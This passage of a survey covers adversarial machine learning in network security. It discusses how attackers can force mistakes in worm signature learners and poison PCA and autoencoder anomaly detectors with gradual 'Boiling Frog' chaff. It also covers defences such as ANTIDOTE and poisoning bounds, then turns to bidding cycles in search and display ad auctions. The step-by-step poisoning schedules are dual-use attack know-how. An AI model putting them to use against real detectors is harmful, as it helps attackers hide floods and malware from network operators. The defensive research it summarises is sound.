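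The table applies the results to a worm with five necessary strings, each with 80 misleading alternatives, so $r$ = 81 and there are 400 misleading strings in all.

| Type of learner | Mistakes an attacker can force | With $n$ = 5 and $r$ = 81 |
|---|---|---|
| Deterministic | $n\log_2 r$ | 32 |
| Uses random choices | $\tfrac12 n\log_2 r$ on average | 16 |
| Never allowed a false positive | $n(r-1)$ false negatives | 400 |
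| Never allowed a false negative | $r^n-1$ false positives | About 3.5 billion |

Polygraph's conjunction learner is close to the third type. It requires a match on every string that the samples share, which keeps false positives rare but lets each of the 400 misleading strings cause a miss. A learner that accepts some errors of both kinds could make far fewer mistakes. Winnow, an older learning algorithm, is guaranteed to make at most $n(\log_2 r+\log_2 n)$ mistakes, or about 43 in this example. Even 32 mistakes could be harmful, though, because a worm keeps infecting computers after each one.

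The proof assumes conditions that favor the defender: every label is correct, the learner may use any kind of rule and not just a list of strings, and the strings that the exploit needs never change. Because those strings stay fixed, the learner eventually finds them. If the attacker could keep changing them, the learner might never stop making mistakes. The attacker has to know roughly how the learner works, but not its exact settings.

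The most important assumption is that the attacker can find enough convincing alternatives for each string. According to the slides on the work by Venkataraman and colleagues, this is likely for systems that rely on traffic statistics, but it depends on the exploit. The bound also weakens if the learner only has to be right about attacks and about harmless traffic that regularly occurs. Let $d$ be the largest fraction of the necessary strings that appear together in normal traffic. For learners that add up a weight for each string, the bound falls to $\log_{1/d} r$. If only two of the five strings appear together, $d$ is 0.4 and the minimum drops from 32 mistakes to about 5. This suggests that automatic signatures have a better chance against exploits that look very different from normal traffic, though it does not guarantee that any particular learner will make so few mistakes.

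### Starting from the flaw instead of the worm

Defenders can also escape the bound by using information that the attacker does not control. In *Towards Automatic Generation of Vulnerability-Based Signatures*, Brumley, Newsome and colleagues (2006) analyse how the vulnerable program processes a sample attack and derive a description of all the inputs that would exploit the same flaw. Extra strings in the worm do not change this description unless they affect whether the exploit works.

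Newsome and colleagues recommended this kind of analysis for the same reason. It can also produce rules that a list of strings cannot express, such as the length at which a message field overflows the memory set aside for it. However, someone has to run the vulnerable program under observation, whereas a system like Autograph only needs a view of traffic entering the network.

The lower bound covers any learning method, so under the same assumptions it applies to a language model that writes signatures from captured traffic alone. A model that also has the vulnerable program's source code might be able to tell which strings the exploit needs. That would leave fewer candidates for each string, so the attacker could force fewer mistakes.

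## A traffic anomaly detector retrained on traffic the attacker supplies

An anomaly detector doesn't need signatures, but it has to learn what is normal from the network's own traffic, and an attacker can send some of that traffic.

*Diagnosing Network-Wide Traffic Anomalies* (Lakhina, Crovella and Diot, 2004) proposed a detector of this kind that later became a standard target for research on poisoning. The detector monitors a backbone network, which carries traffic between cities, using only the volume of traffic on each link. It can detect, for example, a denial-of-service attack, in which the attacker floods a victim with more traffic than the victim can handle.

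### What the main directions leave over

It is hard to tell whether the volume on a single link is abnormal, because it changes with the time of day. But links tend to rise and fall together, partly because people keep similar hours and partly because traffic between two distant cities crosses several links. A network with 54 links therefore produces 54 numbers at each measurement, but most of the variation lies along a few directions, which are fixed combinations of links.

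Principal component analysis (PCA) finds these directions. It first picks the one along which the traffic varies most, then the one at right angles to it that captures most of the remaining variation, and so on. The detector keeps the first $K$ directions, typically four, and treats them as normal. Let $y$ be the list of link volumes at one moment, $\bar y$ their averages, and $P$ a matrix with the $K$ directions as its columns. The leftover, or residual, is

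$$r=(I-PP^{\top})(y-\bar y),$$

where $PP^{\top}(y-\bar y)$ is the part of the deviation that the main directions account for. The detector raises an alarm when $\lVert r\rVert^2$ exceeds a threshold, which it calculates from the leftovers in its training data with a formula called the Q-statistic.

Suppose a network has two links and the detector keeps only the direction in which traffic varies most. Link 1's traffic has a variance of 66, link 2's has a variance of 38, and their covariance is 48. The main direction is (0.8, 0.6), so when link 1 is 8 units above its average, link 2 is typically about 6 above. The variance is 102 along this direction but only 2 across it, so the part of ordinary traffic that lies off the main direction has a standard deviation of about 1.4. For simplicity, assume the alarm goes off when that part reaches three standard deviations, or about 4.2.

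An attacker now floods a victim with 20 units of traffic that cross only link 2. The leftover is 20 × 0.8 = 16, and the alarm goes off.

If the attacker prepares a week earlier, the result is different. At each measurement during that week, the attacker adds either nothing or 15 units to link 2, at random. This meaningless traffic, which researchers call chaff, raises link 2's variance by 56. When the detector retrains, the main direction becomes (0.6, 0.8), which is closer to link 2, and the same flood leaves over only 20 × 0.6 = 12. The chaff has also raised the variance across the main direction from 2 to 30, so the alarm level is now about 16.5 and the flood passes. (The chaff raises link 2's average too, which would help the attacker a little more.)

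### Poisoning the Abilene detector

In *Evading Anomaly Detection through Variance Injection Attacks on PCA*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2008) tested this attack on traffic recorded from Abilene, a backbone network in the United States with 12 sites and 54 links. Thirty of the links ran one way between sites, and each site also had one link into the network and one out of it. The data contain a measurement for every five minutes, or 2,016 a week. The simulated attacker controls one site and wants to launch a flood from it along a particular route without setting off the alarm.

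| Chaff before the flood | Floods missed |
|---|---|
| None | 4% |
| One week, average traffic on the affected links up 4% | 8% |
| One week, average traffic on the affected links up 10% | 24% |
| Three weeks, up 5% each week | 50% |

The one-week figures are for the better of two ways of adding chaff. The simpler way adds either nothing or a fixed amount at random, as in the two-link example. The better way adds chaff when the site's traffic is already above average, and adds more the higher the traffic is. This adds more variance than sending the same chaff at random times, because the variance of a sum includes twice the covariance of its parts. The attacker only needs to see the traffic at the site it controls.

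Attackers need less preparation on some routes than on others. Nelson's dissertation, *Behavior of Machine Learning Algorithms in Adversarial Environments* (2010), measured how much of the traffic on each of Abilene's 144 routes fell outside the clean detector's model of normal traffic. That amount was consistently very small on the two routes between Chicago and Los Angeles, so a flood there was easier to hide.

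Rubinstein and colleagues found that keeping more directions did not protect the detector. A likely reason is that an extra direction can end up describing the chaff.

After a week of chaff at 10%, the detector still caught about three floods in four. Those odds might deter an attacker who needs one particular flood to go unnoticed, but probably not one who can try several times.

### Why gradual poisoning works on a weekly schedule

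An operator could exclude flagged measurements from the detector's retraining data. In the two-link example, this would stop the one-week attack. Adding 15 units to link 2 leaves a residual of over 12, far above the alarm level of 4.2, so the detector would discard most of the chaff.

The attacker can get around this by starting small. The table continues the example with a detector that retrains each week on the previous week's traffic.

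| Week | Traffic added to link 2 | Left over | Alarm level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 or 5 | 4.0 | 4.2 |
| 2 | 0 or 9 | 7.0 | 7.3 |
| 3 | 0 or 15 | 11.0 | 11.2 |
| 4 | Flood of 20 | 12.0 | 16.5 |

Each week's chaff stays just below the alarm level and raises that level for the following week. By the third week, the attacker can add the 15 units that the clean detector would have discarded. This calculation leaves out ordinary variation in traffic, which would push some of the chaff over the alarm level, so a real attacker would have to go more slowly.

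Rubinstein and colleagues call this a Boiling Frog attack. It works because the detector compares each week's traffic with a baseline that already includes the attacker's previous step. The operator can't simply exclude gradual changes from the training data, since the detector is retrained to keep up with them.

Nelson compared weekly growth rates of 1%, 2%, 5% and 15%. The two faster schedules greatly increased the number of missed floods within a few weeks, while the slower ones took many weeks but were harder to notice. If increases of 5% compound, the affected links carry about 16% more traffic after three weeks, so an operator might notice growth by comparing traffic with a month earlier that they would miss by comparing it week to week. But traffic also grows for legitimate reasons, and an attacker with more time could increase the chaff more slowly.

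### A detector based on medians

PCA is easy to poison because it maximizes variance, which depends on squared deviations, so a few extreme measurements have a lot of influence. In *Antidote*, Rubinstein, Nelson and colleagues (2009) therefore replaced it with a method from robust statistics, which looks for estimates that a few bad data points cannot change much. Their detector, ANTIDOTE, makes two changes.

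The first change is that the detector chooses directions with the largest median absolute deviation (MAD) instead of the largest variance. The MAD is the median distance of the measurements from their own median. For example, the measurements −2, −1, 0, 1 and 2 have a variance of 2 and a MAD of 1. If an attacker changes the last one from 2 to 20, the variance rises to about 68, but the MAD is still 1.

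ANTIDOTE also needs a new threshold. Nelson found that with the robust directions, the Q-statistic set the alarm level badly and would have flagged too much normal traffic. ANTIDOTE instead fits a Laplace distribution to the sizes of the leftovers. This distribution has a sharper peak and heavier tails than the normal one. If $m$ is the median size of the leftovers, $d$ is their MAD and $\alpha$ is the share of normal measurements that the operator is willing to flag, the threshold is

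$$m+d\,\log_2\frac{1}{2\alpha}.$$

For a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the threshold is the median plus about nine times the median absolute deviation. A few very large residuals in the training data barely affect it.

Nelson compared the detectors across all possible thresholds, which shows how many floods each one catches at any given rate of false alarms. On clean traffic, the two performed similarly, so the added protection reduced accuracy little. When chaff raised traffic on the affected links by 10%, the PCA detector became much worse and ANTIDOTE only slightly worse. ANTIDOTE also left over a large part of the traffic on every route, including the two between Chicago and Los Angeles, so it had no obvious weak spots. *Integrity Attack Case Study*, a later book chapter by Joseph, Nelson and colleagues (2019), adds that ANTIDOTE had a much lower false-positive rate under poisoning. Poisoned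 directions fit honest traffic less well, so the operator may get more false alarms as well as more missed attacks.

However, medians ignore extreme values only while those values are in the minority. An attacker who adds a moderate amount of chaff during most measurements can still change the MAD, but this takes more traffic and is easier to notice than adding a few bursts.

### How far an attacker can move a learned centre

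The Abilene experiments tested only particular attacks, and a better one might achieve more. In *Security Analysis of Online Centroid Anomaly Detection*, Kloft and Laskov (2010) proved how much any attacker could achieve against a simpler detector. This detector averages its training data to find a centre and flags any point farther from the centre than a fixed radius. The attacker wants to move the centre until a certain attack falls within the radius. The detector learns only from points it accepts, so the attacker's best move is always to send a point just inside the boundary, in the direction of the attack.

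How fast this works depends on which training points the detector keeps. Let $n$ be the number of training points at the start, $i$ the number the attacker has added, and $D$ the distance the centre has moved, in radii. The table covers the case where every new point comes from the attacker.

| Detector's memory | Largest movement | Points needed to move the centre 1 radius, if $n$ = 1,000 | Points needed for 3 radii |
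|---|---|---|---|
| Keeps every point | $\ln(1+i/n)$ | About 1,720 | About 19,100 |
| Always keeps $n$ points | $i/n$ | 1,000 | 3,000 |

If the detector keeps every data point, each new point counts for less than the one before, and the attacker's work grows exponentially with the distance. Nelson and a colleague had already found this in 2006. But such a detector also adapts more and more slowly to changes in legitimate traffic, which defeats the purpose of retraining. With a fixed memory, the attacker's work grows only in proportion to the distance. This held for each of the several rules Kloft and Laskov tried for choosing which old point to drop, including dropping the one most similar to the new point.

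The situation is much better for the operator if honest traffic keeps arriving. Suppose a share $\nu$ of the new points comes from the attacker. Each of these moves the centre forward by $1/n$ of a radius. Honest points are spread around the original centre, so each one pulls the centre back by $D/n$ on average. The expected movement per new point is therefore

$$\frac{\nu-(1-\nu)D}{n},$$

which falls to zero when

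$$D=\frac{\nu}{1-\nu}.$$

However long the attack continues, an attacker who supplies 5% of the traffic can move the detector's centre by at most about 0.05 radii on average, and one who supplies 15% can move it by at most about 0.18.

This assumes that the detector keeps accepting honest traffic. As the centre moves, some honest points may fall outside the radius, so they no longer pull it back. Kloft and Laskov's remedy is to stop retraining and return to a safe version if the false-positive rate exceeds a limit $\alpha$. The bound then becomes

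$$D\le\frac{\nu+\alpha(1-\nu)}{(1-\nu)(1-\alpha)}.$$

With $\nu$ at 10% and $\alpha$ at 0.5%, the limit is 0.117 radii, compared with 0.111 if the detector never rejected honest traffic.

They tested the theory on 2,950 recorded web requests and 20 kinds of attack on web servers. The attacks lay 0.06 to 0.18 radii outside the boundary, so by the formula an attacker would have to supply 5.5% to 15.2% of the traffic to hide them. For one attack on Microsoft's web server software, the formula gave 15.2%, and in a simulation, poisoning failed when the attacker supplied 14% of the traffic and succeeded at 16%.

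Kloft and Laskov note that supplying this much traffic to a busy site could be very expensive. It would be much easier on a small company's server, especially at night. The result also does not apply to the PCA detector. On Abilene, the attacker increased traffic on the affected links by 10%, supplying about 9% of the total, and this was enough to raise missed floods from 4% to 24%. PCA learns from variance, so the timing of the chaff matters as well as the amount.

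### Neural detectors in a water plant

Some neural networks seem harder to poison gradually. *Can't Boil This Frog* (Kravchik and Shabtai, 2020) studied autoencoders, which compress their input into fewer numbers and then try to reconstruct it. An autoencoder trained on normal data reconstructs normal readings well and unusual ones badly, so a large reconstruction error sets off the alarm. The reconstruction error is similar to the PCA detector's leftover, but a neural network can also learn curved relationships.

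The data came from a small water treatment plant in Singapore that researchers built for security experiments. The simulated attacker controls a sensor and wants, for example, to make a tank overflow by reporting a low water level when it is full. The detector retrains on new readings that did not set off the alarm. The attacker knows everything about the detector and sends false readings that move step by step from normal values towards the planned attack.

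Kravchik and Shabtai tried to use poisoning to hide ten attacks taken from the plant's records, and failed with all ten at full strength. When they weakened the attacks, four got through. Three of these failed when the detector also monitored two related sensors. The fourth needed no poisoning, because the weakened attack was already below the alarm threshold of 0.2. Lowering the threshold to 0.1 stopped it.

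They suggest that physics protects the detector, because the water level in a tank depends on how much flows in and out, so a false level has to agree with the readings of other sensors. The network was also small, which made it hard to change its response to the attack without affecting its response to normal readings. In tests on artificial waves, the attacker could sometimes hide a false reading in the lower part of the wave, but not one above its normal peak. Most of the real attacks involved readings above the normal peak. The number of false readings the attacker needed also grew roughly in proportion to the amount of training data.

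Kravchik and Shabtai showed only that two search methods found no way to hide the full attacks, which is weaker evidence than Kloft and Laskov's bound, which covers every possible attack on their detector. In a later paper with Demetrio and another colleague, *Practical Evaluation of Poisoning Attacks on Online Anomaly Detectors* (2022), they put more emphasis on the danger and report that both methods can poison such detectors. They also tested one of the methods on a simulated chemical plant that reacts to the false readings. The reaction makes the attacker's job harder because it can reveal the poison or weaken the attack. The earlier result therefore seems to depend on the size of the attack and on which sensors the detector watches, and it would be risky to assume that neural detectors generally resist poisoning.

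### Why few networks used learned detectors

In *Outside the Closed World* (2010), Sommer and Paxson asked why networks rarely used anomaly detectors based on machine learning, although researchers had published so many. They mostly blamed the nature of the task, and gave several reasons:

- Machine learning is better at recognising things similar to its training examples than at finding something new. A spam filter learns from many examples of both spam and ham, but an anomaly detector sees only normal traffic.
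- Errors are expensive. A shop that recommends the wrong book loses little, whereas every false alarm from an intrusion detector takes up an analyst's time.
- An alarm says that traffic is unusual, but the analyst needs to know whether it is harmful and what to do about it.
- Normal traffic varies a great deal, even within one network.
- Researchers have little realistic public data on which to test a detector.

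Even a detector with a low false alarm rate can produce far more false alarms than real ones. Kloft and Laskov set theirs to flag 0.1% of normal requests. On a site with 10 million normal requests a day, it would produce 10,000 false alarms. If the site also received ten attacks that day and the detector caught them all, only about one alarm in a thousand would be real.

In *Sensitivity of PCA for Traffic Anomaly Detection*, Ringberg, Soule and colleagues (2007) studied a week of traffic from the Abilene and Geant backbone networks. They found the PCA detector difficult to tune in practice, even though nobody was trying to poison it.

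Sommer and Paxson also discussed attackers who deliberately mislead the detector, but thought most networks had more pressing problems. Apruzzese, Ferretti and colleagues (2019), in *Addressing Adversarial Attacks Against Security Systems Based on Machine Learning*, called such attackers a major obstacle to fully automatic defence. Nine years after Sommer and Paxson's paper, they still described machine learning in security as immature, and gave some of the same reasons, including how rare attacks are among the huge number of events on a company's network. They added that most defences against poisoning and evasion tend to cause more false alarms when nobody is attacking. ANTIDOTE's similar performance on clean traffic is therefore a good result, though it comes from one network.

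The research from 2026 partly fits the 2010 argument. Malware classifiers such as those in *Trident* learn from labelled examples of both harmful and harmless programs, so they avoid the first problem on the list. Experts still label some of the new samples. The research does not measure how many networks use learned detectors, so it cannot show whether such detectors are still rare. It suggests that people remain an important part of the process, and that an attacker can exploit how the system chooses what they review.

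### Attacks on the drift detectors that guide retraining

Labelling is expensive, so an operator may use a second model, a drift detector, to find the new samples that differ most from the training data. Experts examine those samples, and the system retrains on them. Yang and colleagues tested what happens when an attacker tries to evade both models. In their main experiments, the experts could examine 500 of a month's new programs, or about 8% of the 6,212 programs in one of the two datasets. To evade detection, a malicious program had to be classified as harmless and stay out of the 500 most unusual samples.

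A program that does both is also left out of the next training set, so retraining does not correct the mistake. This attacker benefits from keeping its malware out of the training data, unlike someone gradually attacking a traffic detector, who needs to get data in.

The attacker in the experiments knew 10% of the original training data and used it to build copies of the models to practise on. It could only change a program in ways that kept it working, such as making the file larger. Yang and colleagues tested two drift detectors:

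- CADE uses an autoencoder to place similar programs close together, then measures how far a new program is from the centre of each class. Larger changes to the malware helped at first, but beyond a certain point they lowered the attacker's success. The classifier found the altered programs more convincing, but CADE had never seen such extreme values and marked the programs as unusual.
- Transcendent, in the version they tested, measures how far a program is from the boundary between harmful and harmless. A strange program far over on the harmless side can look like a safe case, so large changes could still work well.

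An attacker therefore has to prepare differently for each drift detector. An operator can make the attack harder by keeping the choice of detector secret, though an attacker who can try many programs may be able to work out which one is in use.

They also tried a poisoning attack, in which the attacker added a hidden pattern to harmless programs and let them enter the training data with correct labels, so that the system would accept any malware with the same pattern. More poison usually helps against a classifier alone, but with CADE, adding more could reduce the attacker's success. The autoencoder had to tell the poisoned programs apart to reconstruct them all accurately, and there was not enough room for them near the centre of the harmless class, so it moved programs with the pattern further out, where they looked more unusual.

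## Bidding cycles in Overture's search ad auctions

In the early 2000s, advertisers in Overture's search ad auctions repeatedly raised their bids and then suddenly dropped them. Overture supplied search ads to Yahoo and MSN. *Internet Advertising and the Generalized Second Price Auction* (Edelman, Ostrovsky and Schwarz, 2005) describes how Overture's system began. In the mid-1990s, advertisers mostly paid a negotiated flat fee per thousand showings. In 1997, Overture (then called GoTo) let them bid on individual search terms and pay only when someone clicked. Ads appeared in order of bid, highest first. Each advertiser paid its own bid for every click, so this was a first-price auction. Advertisers could change their bids at any time, which changed the order and prices.

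### Why the bids never settled

*Strategic bidder behavior in sponsored search auctions* (Edelman and Ostrovsky, 2007) illustrates the problem with an example of two advertisers. A click is worth 60 cents to the first and 80 cents to the second, and the minimum bid is 5 cents.

1. The first advertiser bids 60 cents. The second bids 61 and takes the top position.
2. The first can't go higher without losing money. It will be in second position whatever it bids, so it drops to 5 cents.
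3. The second now needs only 6 cents to stay on top, so it cuts its bid too.
4. The first can take the top position for 7 cents. The two outbid each other by a cent at a time until the second bids 61 again, and the first drops back to 5.

No pair of bids is stable. If the bids are more than a cent apart, the top advertiser pays more than it needs to. If they are a cent apart, the lower advertiser does better either by outbidding the other or by dropping to the minimum bid.

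Automatic bidding tools made this worse. An advertiser set a maximum price per click in Overture's tool, which raised the bid a cent at a time to get the highest position possible within that limit. The tool also saved money by lowering bids that were higher than necessary, for example from 80 cents to 61 when the next bid was 60. When two advertisers on the same search term used such tools, their bids rose slowly, fell suddenly and rose again. Edelman and Ostrovsky found this pattern most of the time for most keywords in Overture's data from 2002 and 2003. The advertiser that valued the top position most held it only about half the time, or less if more than two were competing for it.

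### What the cycles cost Overture

Suppose there is only one ad slot. The price climbs in equal steps from the minimum $\varepsilon$ to the lower of the two valuations, $V$, and spends the same time at each step. The average price per click is then

$$\frac{V+\varepsilon}{2}=\frac{60+5}{2}=32.5\text{ cents}.$$

In a second-price auction, both advertisers could bid what a click is worth to them, and the winner would pay 60 cents. The cycle therefore costs the seller 46% of its revenue.

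The comparison is harder when a search page has several slots, as most do. Edelman and Ostrovsky used the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction, in which each winner pays the amount that the other bidders lose because of its presence. An advertiser in this auction can never do better than bidding its true value.

They obtained every bid on 1,000 of Overture's top keywords from June 2002 to June 2003. Since they could not observe what a click was worth to each advertiser, they used the advertiser's highest bid each week as its value for that week. They then calculated what a VCG auction would have earned if everyone had bid those values. They assumed that an ad in second position gets 77.7% as many clicks as the top ad, and that this share falls to 7.8% for the tenth. The table gives the estimated VCG revenue divided by Overture's actual revenue. Popular keywords are those with at least ten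 bidders on average.

| VCG revenue relative to actual revenue | All keywords | Popular keywords |
|---|---|---|
| 10th percentile | 0.36 | 0.95 |
| Median | 0.68 | 1.06 |
| 90th percentile | 0.92 | 1.13 |
| Average | 0.66 | 1.07 |

On most keywords, the truthful VCG auction would have earned less than the auction with cycles. VCG prices are low when there are few bidders, because a winner then does little harm to the others. If the two advertisers in the example compete for two slots, the top one only pushes the other down one position, and the other loses 22.3% of its clicks. VCG would charge the top advertiser about 17 cents a click (the 5-cent minimum plus 22.3% of the 55 cents that the other could earn on a click), compared with an average of 32.5 cents in the sawtooth. When there are more advertisers than slots, every winner keeps another advertiser off the page and pays more.

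Edelman and Ostrovsky emphasise the figure for popular keywords because valuable keywords were attracting more bidders over time. When they wrote, many already had more bidders than the busiest keywords in the data. They also call their estimates lower bounds because they assume that advertisers never bid more than a click is worth to them. Under that assumption, the highest bid of the week cannot exceed the true value, but it might be far below it. In the two-slot example, the first advertiser earns more in second position at 5 cents than in top position at any price above about 17 cents, so if it compared the two it might never bid close to 60 cents.

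The evidence that cycles cost Overture money is much weaker than the evidence that they occurred. If the value of a click changes during the week, the highest bid reflects its peak, and the lower bound applies that peak to the whole week. Edelman and Ostrovsky acknowledge that values may change, and chose one week as a compromise. The 7% gain could disappear if the peaks were slightly too high, or if clicks fell with position at different rates from those assumed. The estimate also assumes that advertisers would bid truthfully, but those who had learned to bid low might have kept doing so for a while. The data don't include revenue by keyword, so the 1.07 figure gives every popular keyword equal weight.

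### The generalized second-price auction

Google started its pay-per-click auction in February 2002 with the generalized second-price rule, under which each advertiser pays just enough to beat the bid below it. Overture later switched to the same rule. In the two-advertiser example, if the second advertiser bids 60 cents, the one that values a click at 80 cents pays about 60 cents no matter how much higher it bids. The second advertiser pays the minimum for second position whether it bids 5 cents or 60, so neither has a reason to cut its bid.

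Advertisers may still gain by bidding less than a click is worth to them, as Edelman and colleagues show with three bidders and two slots. A click is worth 10, 4 and 2 dollars to the three bidders, and the top slot gets 200 clicks an hour. If all three bid truthfully, the first bidder gets the top slot at 4 dollars a click and makes 200 × (10 − 4) = 1,200 dollars an hour. If it bids 3 dollars instead, it gets the second slot at 2 dollars a click. The table shows when the lower bid earns more, and gives the same comparison under VCG.

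| Clicks per hour in second slot | Auction | First bidder's hourly profit, bidding 10 dollars | First bidder's hourly profit, bidding 3 dollars |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | Generalized second-price | 1,200 | 800 |
| 100 | VCG | 1,400 | 800 |
| 199 | Generalized second-price | 1,200 | 1,592 |
| 199 | VCG | 1,598 | 1,592 |

At half the price, the second slot is the better deal when it gets almost as many clicks as the first. In this example, the first bidder gains by bidding low whenever the second slot gets more than 150 clicks an hour. VCG removes this incentive by charging little extra for the top slot when it is only slightly better. If the second slot gets 199 clicks an hour, the first bidder pays 402 dollars an hour for the top slot under VCG, instead of 800.

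For the same bids, the generalized second-price auction always earns at least as much as VCG, but advertisers may bid differently in the two auctions. Edelman and colleagues looked for stable sets of bids, in which no advertiser would want to swap places and prices with the one above it. In the stable set that earns the seller the least, every advertiser pays what it would pay under VCG. In that set, with 100 clicks in the second slot, the second bidder bids 3 dollars instead of 4, and the first pays 600 dollars an hour.

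Search engines may have had several reasons not to adopt the Vickrey-Clarke-Groves (VCG) auction. It is hard to explain to advertisers, its effect on revenue is uncertain, and revenue might fall during the switch because advertisers would be slow to raise their bids.

### Rankings that kept changing in 2005

Edelman and Ostrovsky checked whether the new rule had stopped the strategic bidding. They no longer had the bids, so they recorded the order of the ads for ten search terms on Google and Yahoo about every seven minutes from March 23 to April 4, 2005. On both sites, an ad stayed on top for a median of 14 minutes. They doubted that the value of a click changed that often.

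The results differed greatly between search terms. For "contact lenses", the median was 21 minutes on Yahoo and more than a day on Google. For "car rent", the same company stayed on top on Yahoo for the whole period, while the median on Google was 14 minutes.

A median of 14 minutes can also exaggerate how unstable the ranking was. In the published extract for "arthritis" on Google, one ad was on top about 98% of the time, but a rival replaced it for about seven minutes on seven occasions. These short interruptions bring the median down to 14 minutes. Edelman and Ostrovsky suggest that the leading advertiser used fast software and the rival reacted slowly, but concede that without the bids they can't rule out technical causes. On Google, the order also depended on predicted click rates, so an ad could lose the top position without anyone changing a bid.

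### Jamming, balanced bidding and what decides between them

In *Cyclical Bid Adjustments in Search-Engine Advertising*, Zhang and Feng (2011) argue that both payment rules can produce cycles. In their model, two advertisers take turns bidding for two slots and consider future profits as well as current ones. In the first-price version, the bids climb until the advertiser with the higher valuation jumps to a bid that the other can't afford to beat. The other then lowers its bid to the minimum, and the cycle starts again.

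The second-price version needs the further assumption that an advertiser with several equally profitable bids chooses the one that costs its competitor most. Advertisers call this bid jamming. Ganchev, Kulesza and colleagues, in *Empirical Price Modeling for Sponsored Search*, give an example with bids of 100, 75 and 60 cents. If the second advertiser raises its bid to 99 cents, it still pays 61 cents a click, but the top advertiser's price rises from 76 cents to a dollar. The higher price may use up the top advertiser's budget.

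In Zhang and Feng's model, a jammed advertiser can keep paying the high price or drop its bid to the minimum and restart the cycle. It keeps paying if it values clicks much more than its competitor does, so cycles are more likely when the valuations are close. Cycles are also more likely when the top slot gets many more clicks than the second, because advertisers then gain more by winning it.

Zhang and Feng tested for bidding cycles using one keyword from a first-price auction and one from a second-price auction. The first-price data were a year of bids from Yahoo's records for 2002, when Overture ran the auction. The second-price data covered about three months in 2009 on the Chinese search engine Baidu. They used a statistical model to sort the bids into rising and falling phases. A rising phase lasted about 17 bids at Yahoo and about seven at Baidu. They estimate that a full cycle took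 29 hours at Yahoo and 8 hours at Baidu.

Zhang and Feng calculated these times from the median gap between bids. Some gaps were very long, so using the average gap would give cycles of about 85 and 28 hours. Their sample of two keywords is also small, and they say that their results do not prove their theory.

They also doubt that automatic bidding tools fully explain the cycles. These tools usually check a keyword at fixed intervals, but the bids in their data did not arrive at regular times. Advertisers who used a tool also still had to choose its strategy. This is consistent with Edelman and Ostrovsky's view that tools made an already unstable auction worse.

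Cary, Das and colleagues (2007), in *On Best-Response Bidding in GSP Auctions*, came to a more optimistic result for the generalized second-price auction. They studied a rule called balanced bidding. An advertiser first picks the slot that would earn it the most if nobody else changed their bid. Many different bids would win that slot at the same price. The rule chooses the bid at which the advertiser would be equally happy with the next slot up if it had to pay that bid for it. Let $v$ be the value of a click, $\theta_s$ the number of clicks in slot $s$ and $p_s$ the price of that slot. The bid $b$ then satisfies

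$$\theta_s(v-p_s)=\theta_{s-1}(v-b).$$

In the three-bidder example with 100 clicks in the second slot, the second bidder can make 100 × (4 − 2) = 200 dollars an hour there. It would make the same in the top slot at 3 dollars a click, so it bids 3 dollars.

Cary and colleagues proved that if everyone follows this rule and one randomly chosen advertiser updates its bid at a time, the bids are certain to settle. Every advertiser then pays what it would pay under VCG. In one simulation with ten bidders, the bids settled after 329 updates.

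With three or more slots, the result depends on when each advertiser updates its bid. Cary and colleagues give an example in which three advertisers with almost equal valuations update at the same moment. The lowest slot looks cheap, so all three bid about 130 for it. Those low bids make the top slot look cheap, so they all bid about 145. That makes the top slot too expensive, and they all return to 130. The bids can also cycle if advertisers update one at a time in a fixed order.

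The proof differs from Zhang and Feng's model mainly in how it assumes advertisers behave. In the three-bidder example, a jamming bidder would bid $9.99 if the top bid were $10. The top bidder could retaliate by dropping to $9.98, and the jammer would then pay $9.98 for clicks worth $4. This retaliation wouldn't hurt a bidder that follows the balanced rule, because it would be just as well off in the top slot at $3.

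There is some evidence of jamming in Overture's bids. In auctions from late 2006, Ganchev and colleagues found more bids within a cent of the one above than their models of independent bidding predicted. However, they observed each auction only once, and some advertisers may have bid a cent above the next lowest bid to avoid being jammed. In *Equilibrium Bids in Sponsored Search Auctions*, Börgers, Cox and colleagues (2008) tried to explain Overture's bids from 2004 as stable best responses. For most advertisers, this worked only over fairly short periods, after which they had to assume that valuations had suddenly changed. Real bids therefore may not have settled where Cary's rule leads.

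### Display ads return to first prices

Search engines gave up first-price auctions in the early 2000s, but sellers of display ads, which appear on ordinary web pages, later adopted them. Goke, Weintraub and colleagues (2021) describe the reasons in *Bidders' Responses to Auction Format Change in Internet Display Advertising Auctions*. Website owners saw that the highest bid was often far above the second highest, which set the price. Ad sellers responded with minimum prices that changed in real time, and advertisers suspected that some sellers set these minimums after seeing the bids. A first-price auction removes this suspicion because the winner knows it will pay its own bid.

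According to *Bid Shading by Win-Rate Estimation and Surplus Maximization* (2020), almost all major display auctions had switched to first-price auctions by 2020. Google announced the change for Ad Manager, its auction system for larger websites, in March 2019. AdSense, its service for smaller websites, completed the switch on November 17, 2021. Search Engine Roundtable reported that the AdSense change did not apply to search ads.

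Advertisers now had to bid less than an ad was worth to them, a practice called bid shading. If showing an ad is worth $10 and the highest competing bid is $1, a bidder makes $8.99 by offering $1.01 but nothing by offering $10. The bidder has to estimate the competing bid, though, and loses the ad slot if it bids too low. Software shades bids by predicting how likely each possible bid is to win.

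Goke and colleagues studied how fast bidders learned this on Xandr, an ad exchange where four groups of websites switched between 2017 and 2020. They compared prices on these websites with those on websites that had not switched. A second method gave more weight to comparison websites whose earlier prices had moved similarly.

| Date of switch | Price jump, first method | Price jump, second method | What happened next |
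|---|---|---|---|
| September 2017 | 73% | 43% | Still higher after 60 days |
| September 2019 | 34% | 25% | Mostly gone after about 10 weeks |
| April 2020 | 41% | 25% | Gone after about a month by the first method, 15 weeks by the second |
| June 2020 | 63% | No clear jump | Gone after about a month by the first method |

If bidders had shaded their bids correctly from the start, the price would have moved straight to its new level. Goke and colleagues think many of them shaded too little at first and learned over the following weeks. In three of the four cases, prices rose less for advertisers that used Xandr's own bidding software than for other advertisers, which suggests the software shaded more.

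A seller that looked only at the first month would have overestimated its gain from the new format. Price per ad sold can also be misleading. In the month after the September 2019 switch, the average price rose by 21%, but the websites sold 43% fewer ads and their daily revenue fell by 31%.

The study reports nothing like Overture's sawtooth, though its daily averages could hide short cycles. One likely reason is that display bidders have less to react to. At Overture, bids stood until someone changed them, and bidding software could determine exactly how much to change a bid. A display exchange runs a new auction each time someone loads a page. Google also said that in its new auction, no buyer would receive another buyer's price before bidding.

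### Automated bidders since 2025

Bidders can still cycle if the seller gives them information to react to. *Bidder Feedback in First-Price Auctions for Video Advertising* (2025) simulated automated bidders in 10,000 auctions from an exchange's records, each for several ads in one video break. The bidders adjusted their bids in response to one of three kinds of feedback. With two of these kinds, bids settled in over 99% of the auctions and never cycled. With the third, which was based on VCG prices, bids also usually settled, but they cycled in over 8% of the auctions with three bidders.

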